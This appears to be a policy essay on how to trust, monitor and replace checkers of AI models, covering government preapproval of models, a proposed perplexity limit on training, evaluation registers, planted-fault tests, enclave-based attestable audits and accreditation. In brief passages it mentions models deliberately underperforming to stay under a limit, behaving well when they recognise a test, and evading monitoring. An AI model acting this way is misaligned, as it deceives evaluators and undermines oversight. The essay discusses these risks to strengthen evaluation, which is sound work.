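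The government then restricted models by other means. On 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models, which returned on 1 July. At the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 on 26 June only to a small group of partners. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, quotes an Axios report that the administration gave OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch on 8 July.

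Adam Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026), published by Lawfare in October, argues that the treatment of Anthropic was an implicit threat to every other developer and uses the term "de facto" licensing. Critics on the right had reached a similar view earlier. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) described the order in June as creating an involuntary preapproval regime.

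The government finalised its framework in August but did not publish it. Conner wrote in October that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered, or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with foreign governments. The second question matters to AISI, which Anthropic left out of its testing of Mythos 5.1 in September. The National Security Agency, an American spy agency, has a key role in the testing. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies were taking part.

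A government checker avoids one weakness of the rating agencies, since a developer can't take its model to a more lenient government. But if the government doesn't publish its requirements, outsiders can't tell whether a model met them. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Biden administration, called the process an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS, a business news site.

Conner accepts that the restrictions on Mythos may have been legitimate, because a government may need to act quickly against a dangerous model. He proposes that Congress authorise temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, review by the courts and possibly a power for Congress to overrule them. Courts and legislators could then examine the checker's decisions, although they would still rely on the government's testers for much of the technical evidence.

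On 29 September, six AI developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

### OpenAI's proposed limit

Laws also need a way to decide which models are dangerous enough to check. California's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year were trained with less than that. Better training methods had produced stronger models without continual increases in computing, so the threshold no longer covers all the most capable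 models.

In November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a different measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). *Perplexity* measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the correct next word a probability of 1/2 and the one after that 1/8, its perplexity is √(2 × 8), or 4. On average, its predictions are as uncertain as a choice between four equally likely words. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the *loss*, which is lower when predictions are better.

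Pachocki wants developers to agree on common limits, "based on perplexity and other measurements", and not to cross one until people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a stated milestone. The post predicts further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, but not what they will be. That uncertainty is part of the case for using perplexity, because ordinary tests can only look for abilities that somebody has thought of.

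Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December with three objections in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The first is that loss measures only *pretraining*, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers then use *reinforcement learning*, which rewards the model for doing tasks well and can greatly improve it without changing the loss. The table gives the figures for OpenAI's models from Faisal's account. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

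| Model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit. Among models with downloadable weights, capability at a fixed perplexity rose about 52% as fast as the best models' capability did overall. If the same pattern holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov says is far from certain, a limit might at most roughly halve the pace of progress.

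Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make a model's loss look worse without weakening the model. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite on any text containing a Z, but it could still be extremely capable. More subtly, a developer could shift a tenth of the probability from every real word to nonsense words. This raises the loss by −ln 0.9, or about 0.11, and anyone using the model could undo the change by ignoring the nonsense words. An auditor would probably catch such a crude trick, but Larsen and colleagues warn that it may be unclear which changes to training count as cheating.

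Honest figures can also be hard to compare. Models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and companies divide text differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 117. If one divides the passage into 130 tokens and the other into 180, their average losses are 0.90 and 0.65. If the limit barred losses below 0.68 per token, only the second model would be in breach. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, says a comparison per token would put Anthropic closer to any limit than OpenAI for this reason. Scoring models per character on a shared set of test texts would remove this particular problem. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could assemble such a set fairly easily.

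The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to make models depart from what people intend. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, says Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents.

Kaplan would keep measuring loss and also measure a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. This would make it harder for a company to satisfy the limits by manipulating one number. But faulty tests and leaked answers can distort a capability score built from benchmarks, and a model might deliberately do badly to stay under a limit.

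Despite these objections, Larsen and colleagues still support a perplexity limit as a first step, because companies could amend it as they discovered its faults. But they warn that developers might keep finding better training methods while the limit held, and then advance very quickly once it was relaxed or broken. They also note that Pachocki's post doesn't specify who would judge compliance. Kaplan suggests placing outside auditors inside the companies, where they could measure models that the public can't use.

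## How can trust in a checker be limited, monitored and withdrawn?

A hospital that needs outside checkers can still limit how much it relies on each one, detect when one is failing and prepare to replace it. AI evaluators have tried several of the remedies below, but usually one at a time and on a small scale.

### Verdicts that state their limits

When a checker reports only a pass, readers have to guess the conditions behind it, and they usually assume the pass covers more than it does. The checker can prevent some of this by reporting which version it tested, the settings it used, the access it had, what it left out and when the verdict expires.

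A developer has a commercial reason to submit a cautious model for testing and sell a more useful one. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025) suggests giving each model version an arbitrary identifier, which would expose a swap without revealing how the model works.

An expiry date matters because products change. Pratt's *Can assurance help build AI systems that we can trust* reports that assurers say they do most of their work before a system goes into use. Suppose there is a 3% chance each month that an update makes the hospital's chatbot unsafe. A verdict that was right in January then has a 9% chance of being wrong after three months and a 31% chance after a year. The verdict should also lapse when the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools.

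A checker can write longer statements at almost no cost, but repeating tests takes money. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, describes a new joint offering from the American accountants' institute and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. The offering includes quarterly retesting. Standard formats for reporting results include *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), for tests of chemical and biological risks, and *Evaluation Cards* (2026). These formats help careful readers, but a press office can still quote a single line from a report.

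### "Passed safety evaluation", rewritten

Suppose the chatbot's developer advertises that it "passed safety evaluation". A statement that the hospital could use might read as follows, with invented details:

> We tested version 2.1 of the chatbot on 2–6 November 2026, through its public interface and with web search off. We asked 500 questions that adult patients had sent to clinics, all in English. The developer had not seen the questions. Two doctors graded every answer. They found 470 acceptable (94%, with a margin of error of about 2 points) and judged that 9 of the other 30 could have led to serious harm. We did not test other languages, questions about children, long conversations or deliberate attempts to misuse the chatbot. The developer paid for this test but could not block publication. We ran one earlier test, on version 2.0, in which 88% of answers were acceptable. This result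 expires on 6 February 2027, or as soon as the developer changes the model, its instructions or its tools. We set no pass mark and have not judged whether the chatbot is safe enough for any particular use.

The hospital can now compare the test with its own plans. If it wants to turn web search on or use the chatbot on a children's ward, it has no relevant result and must ask for another test. If its plans match, it can estimate the harm. Nine potentially harmful answers in 500 is 1.8%, so 2,000 similar questions a month would produce about 36. Because the estimate rests on only nine answers, the true figure could be anywhere from about 15 to 70, but even at 15 the hospital might decide to have a nurse review the answers first.

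### Fewer permissions for checking tools

The attack on Trivy spread because a scanner that needed only to read code could also reach passwords. Operators of checking tools can prevent this by giving each tool a separate environment, read-only access and no credentials for publishing software. This change mostly takes engineering time, and LiteLLM began making it after its own breach.

*A CA That Produces Evidence, Not Promises*, an engineer's post on the blog Unmitigated Risk, takes the idea further in a design for a certificate authority. One program decides whether an applicant qualifies, and another, on a separate system, signs the certificate. The signing program re-checks whatever evidence it can, so an attacker who controls the first program gets neither the signing key nor automatic approval. The engineer concedes that if the first program sends only its conclusion that an applicant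 controls a web address, the signing program can't check whether that is true.

Auditors of AI companies often need more access than they now get, so even the minimum necessary access may have to be deep. A sensible rule would give them only the access they need to answer their question and revoke it when the audit ends.

### No release on a single pass

A developer or regulator can guard against problems that one checker misses by requiring a new model to pass several kinds of check, any of which can block its release. Desai, who runs an assurance firm, argues that technical evaluators understand how models behave, while assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls, and that neither group can assess everything. The joint offering with AIUC combines the two kinds of work, but AI developers don't appear to have adopted a general rule that models must pass several kinds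 of check.

This causes delays and makes more safe products wrongly fail, so developers need a way to appeal. If they can appeal by hiring a replacement checker, they will keep trying new ones until one approves the product. The original checker or a fixed panel should therefore hear the appeal and publish its reasons.

### A register of every evaluation

A public register would make it harder to hide unfavourable results. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a team that runs three studies and publishes only the favourable one. Evaluators would register each test before starting it, listing the version, the method and any pass mark. They would later add the result or the reason for stopping, and withdrawn tests would stay on the register.

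Suppose 20% of chatbots are unsafe, and a test passes 95% of safe ones and 10% of unsafe ones. The table shows how much evidence of safety a single advertised pass provides, assuming errors in different tests are independent.

| What the buyer knows | Chance that the chatbot is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The developer ran one test, and the chatbot passed | 3% |
| The developer ran four tests and advertised a pass, but the buyer can't see the other results | 8% |
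| A register shows one pass and three failures | Over 99% |

Registration also stops evaluators from choosing a scoring method after seeing the results. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026), a study of how the software around a model affects its safety scores, found that the choice of scoring method could create or reverse an apparent effect. It describes advance registration as "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". PREP-eval, a draft protocol cited in *Evaluation Cards*, would introduce such registration.

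Medicine has a precedent for enforcing a register, which Brundage and colleagues cite. In 2004 the editors of leading medical journals announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance. For AI, a public body or non-profit could keep the register at little cost, but it would work only if buyers and regulators ignored unregistered results. Developers would object to revealing unreleased models, so entries could stay sealed until launch. Developers could still practise on similar questions in private, which a register wouldn't show.

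### Testing the checkers

A checker's clean record doesn't show whether it would catch a dangerous system. An outside body can test this by secretly including systems with known faults in the checker's ordinary work. Medical laboratories already take such tests, in which they analyse samples whose contents the organiser already knows.

The number of test cases needed depends on how reliable the checker has to be. A checker that misses 10% of faulty systems has less than a 5% chance of catching 29 in a row (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). So if it catches all 29, we can be fairly confident that its miss rate is below 10%. Reaching the same confidence that the rate is below 1% takes 299 cases without a miss.

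An automated judge can grade 299 transcripts in minutes, so this kind of test is practical for judges and scanners. UK AISI tested its cheating monitor in a similar way. Testing an auditor on 299 faulty AI companies is impossible, but a company's directors could agree to plant a few faults in its records, such as missing safety reviews, and see whether the auditor notices.

Whoever accredits checkers could run these tests. The main expense is making new cases, which are needed because a checker that recognises old ones will look better than it is. The cases also cover only faults that somebody has thought of, so they probably would not have included eMudhra's tiny private keys.

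### Reports of evaluators' own mistakes

Certificate authorities must explain their errors in public, but AI evaluators mostly decide for themselves whether to do so. AISI disclosed its July 2026 incident promptly, and Anthropic published the results of its search for similar ones. *Closing the AI Trust Gap* (Papakonstantinou, Canca and colleagues, 2026) summarises the EU AI Act's duties to report serious incidents. These duties fall on companies that build or use AI, not on those that test it.

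A professional body could require evaluators to report whenever they harm outsiders, test the wrong version, leak their questions or discover that a grader was faulty. Each report has to list the affected verdicts so that a hospital, for example, can check whether it relied on one of them. These reports would take little work to write, but they would embarrass the evaluator. Partnership on AI recommends that overseeing bodies also set up channels for complaints and whistleblowers, which would help uncover mistakes that evaluators prefer to keep quiet.

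### Proof that a test was run

An evaluator can't easily prove which model it tested, and a dishonest one could invent the score. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running tests inside an *enclave*, a sealed-off part of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner can't normally read or alter. Each file is identified by its hash, a short code computed from the file's contents.

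1. The enclave starts from published software and creates an encryption key. A chip signs a statement containing the key and the software's hash, so outsiders can confirm what is running.
2. The developer sends in the model, and the auditor sends in the test program and questions. Both encrypt their material, so neither can see the other's.
3. The enclave runs the test and produces one overall result. The chip signs a statement that ties this result to the hashes of the model, the test program and the questions, and the statement goes into a public log.
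4. When a customer later uses the model through an enclave, the enclave refuses to run it unless its hash matches the log.

This would expose a developer that swapped models after the test. It would also protect the auditor's questions, which the developer can otherwise record when they pass through its servers.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's enclaves and ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks on a small Llama model. Running the model this way cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, about 48 times the 12 cents it cost on an ordinary graphics processor. The paper's headline figure of 21.7 times seems to cover only the move to a slower kind of processor, not the enclave, which roughly doubles the cost again. The expense is trivial for a small model, at $29 for a test that generates 500,000 tokens, but the test would take about three days instead of 41 minutes.

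Model size is the harder problem. The prototype had to use a compressed model, which scored 51.4% on a broad knowledge test, while the uncompressed one scored 58.9% on a graphics processor. The method can prove that a compressed model came from a particular original, but not that the two behave alike. Newer graphics processors with built-in enclaves might cut the overhead to about five times, but when the paper appeared, they couldn't combine several processors in one enclave, which the largest models require.

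A signed result proves that a stated model got a stated score on a stated test, but not that the test measured the right thing. The chip would still sign the score if a third of the answer key were wrong, or if the model got a perfect score by behaving well because it recognised the test. Building a good test is a separate problem, which the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls "notoriously difficult".

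The design also assumes that nobody blocks messages, so a developer who controlled the machine might cut the connection before a bad result reached the log. Registering the test beforehand would help, because the missing result would then be obvious.

### Accreditation that someone can revoke

A buyer can stop trusting a bad auditor, but other buyers may never hear why. Accreditation solves this if a recognised body examines auditors, lists those that qualify and removes those that no longer do.

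Accreditation already exists for one kind of AI work. *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard* (O'Bannon, 2026) reported in July 2026 that the accounting firm Aprio could now certify companies' management of AI. But a company can meet the management standard and still sell a poor chatbot. In Britain, the national accreditation service could assess a wider range of firms. ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* says the main drawback is that few technical standards yet exist to assess them against.

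American policy has mostly called for auditors before deciding who qualifies as one. Desai points out that the White House accord of September 2026 asks for independent assessments without defining independence or the assessors' qualifications. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (2026), an opinion column in the Chicago Tribune, says the state's new law requires an audit by a profession that doesn't exist. Without agreed qualifications, it is hard to remove an auditor because nobody can show that the auditor has fallen short of them.

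Two American schemes would begin to fill the gap:

- Connecticut will run a voluntary pilot in which the state may approve up to five verification organisations. According to the Connecticut General Assembly (2026), the law also requires an evaluation of the pilot.
- Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors and assign them to audits, with money from fees that AI companies opt in to paying. Assignment would stop developers from choosing a lenient auditor, but a developer that feared scrutiny could decline to join.

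The power to revoke helps only if someone uses it, and TRUSTe hardly ever did.

### Withdrawal dates and substitutes

Browser makers have learned to announce in advance which certificates they will reject and from when. AI evaluators and their customers don't appear to have a comparable procedure, so a scandal would leave each buyer to improvise. An accreditation body could publish a schedule such as this one:

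| What went wrong | New verdicts | Existing verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker controlled the checker | Rejected at once | Suspended if issued since the break-in, until someone repeats the check |
| A test or grader was faulty | Rejected until the checker fixes it | Rechecked within 30 days, riskiest uses first |
| The checker hid a conflict of interest | Rejected at once | Rechecked within 90 days by someone else |
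| The checker repeatedly broke minor rules | Rejected after a date announced in advance | Valid until they expire |

The approach in the last row spares customers who did nothing wrong, and expiry dates keep the wait short. Fixed dates also make it harder for a large checker to bargain for more time, as Symantec in effect did.

These measures work only if another organisation can take over from the checker. Suppose Connecticut approves five organisations of equal capacity and each is 90% busy. If the state removes one, the other four can absorb only 44% of its work (0.4 ÷ 0.9). AISI left a similar gap when it suspended its riskiest tests in 2026.

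A buyer can prepare to replace its main checker by having a second one repeat perhaps a tenth of the work each year. This costs somewhat more, but it gives the buyer a comparison between the two and a substitute that has already examined the product. The buyer's contracts should also require "a pass from an accredited checker" without naming one, and give the buyer a right to the transcripts so that a new checker doesn't have to start from scratch.

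### Approving the assessors or certifying the product

Two of the fullest proposals come from Partnership on AI, which wants to make the assessors trustworthy, and Papakonstantinou and colleagues, who want independent certificates for AI systems.

| | Partnership on AI | Papakonstantinou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what gets approval | People and firms that assess AI | AI systems in actual use |
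| Basis for approval | Competence tests, continuing training, ethical standards | Evidence of benefits as well as harms avoided, throughout a system's life |
| What buyers see | A public register of assessors | A certificate with several tiers, for comparing systems |
| Protection against bad checkers | Peer review, published disciplinary outcomes, deregistration, insurance | Public-interest governance, disclosure of methods and conflicts, reviews of whether certifiers agree |

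Papakonstantinou and colleagues answer three objections, including that companies lack the necessary measurements. They reply that leading developers already produce test results, monitoring logs and incident records, which a certifier could verify and standardise. The lowest tier would need little more than that. But developers produce this evidence themselves and may select what to include, so the lowest tier could simply restate the company's own account in a standard form.

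One objection to voluntary certification is that law has more authority. Some proponents of certification agree, but argue that it can give buyers something to use while legislators catch up. They cite Connecticut's pilot as a sign that policymakers see the need.

The most practical objection is that buyers may care more about price and convenience than about certification. The paper proposes building certificates into procurement rules, insurance pricing and regulation. This would probably work, as it did for SOC 2 reports once large customers demanded them. But it would also make the certifier hard to replace, and demand for a certificate doesn't ensure that anyone does the checking behind it. The accusations against Delve concern SOC 2 reports.

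The paper also rated ten existing schemes, and only the Swiss Digital Trust Label scored "strong" as a signal to the market. But that label's criteria don't cover diagnostic accuracy, so a hospital can find a signal easy to read and still learn little from it about its main risk.

Partnership on AI's proposal is more useful for dealing with bad checkers because it sets out how to remove them. Buyers would still have a list of respectable assessors but no easy way to compare products, a gap certification is meant to fill. The two approaches could be combined, with accredited assessors issuing bounded certificates. Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than people, and that risk applies to both approaches.

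### Where does checking stop?

Checking the checkers does not have to go on forever, because in practice each new layer removes fewer errors than the last. Suppose a checker misses 10 unsafe products a year, and each further layer catches half of what remains. The first extra layer catches 5 and the second catches 2.5. If a layer costs as much as the harm from 4 unsafe products, only the first is worth adding. Checking can therefore stop at a checker that is still fallible. Nobody checks that last checker's judgments, and there are three main proposals for what should support trust in them.

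Public evidence lets anyone repeat a check instead of taking the checker's word. This works well for claims that are easy to test and have a definite answer, such as whether a hash matches. It works less well for AI evaluations, because evaluators have to keep their questions secret. Evidence can also be public without anyone reading it, as happened with eMudhra's keys. Even signed evidence requires trust in whoever stands behind the signatures, which in the design from Unmitigated Risk means the chip makers and the organisations that vouch for the public log. These are new roots of trust, though they may have less reason to lie about any particular test.

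Liability gives a checker a financial reason to be careful even when nobody is watching. Suppose an auditor saves $200,000 by skipping work, which adds a 5% chance of missing a flaw that causes $10 million of harm. If victims can prove the auditor's fault in one case in five, its expected bill is $100,000, so skipping the work is profitable. If they can prove it in half of cases, the expected bill rises to $250,000 and the auditor loses money by skipping the work. Liability therefore depends on records good enough to prove fault, and on the auditor having enough money or insurance to pay. Partnership on AI would require insurance only once the market for it is mature enough. Insurers would also check which auditors are careful, and would lose money when they were wrong. Liability does little about harms that nobody notices or can trace, and compensation cannot reverse a patient's death.

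Checkers can examine one another, so that none has final authority. American accounting firms already review each other's work, and AI evaluators could repeat samples of each other's tests. This costs less than a new supervisory body and uses the few people with the right skills. But firms that expect to be reviewed by their rivals next year may go easy on them this year, and evaluators who use the same automated judge will confirm each other's errors. Assigning reviewers at random and planting faults for them to find would reduce both problems.

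Public evidence is the best place to stop checking the factual parts of a verdict, such as which model the evaluator tested, how many tests it ran and what score came out. It can't settle whether a score of 94% is good enough or whether the questions covered the real dangers. Mutual checking and liability are probably the best available support for those judgements, and the hospital remains responsible for deciding what risk its patients should face.
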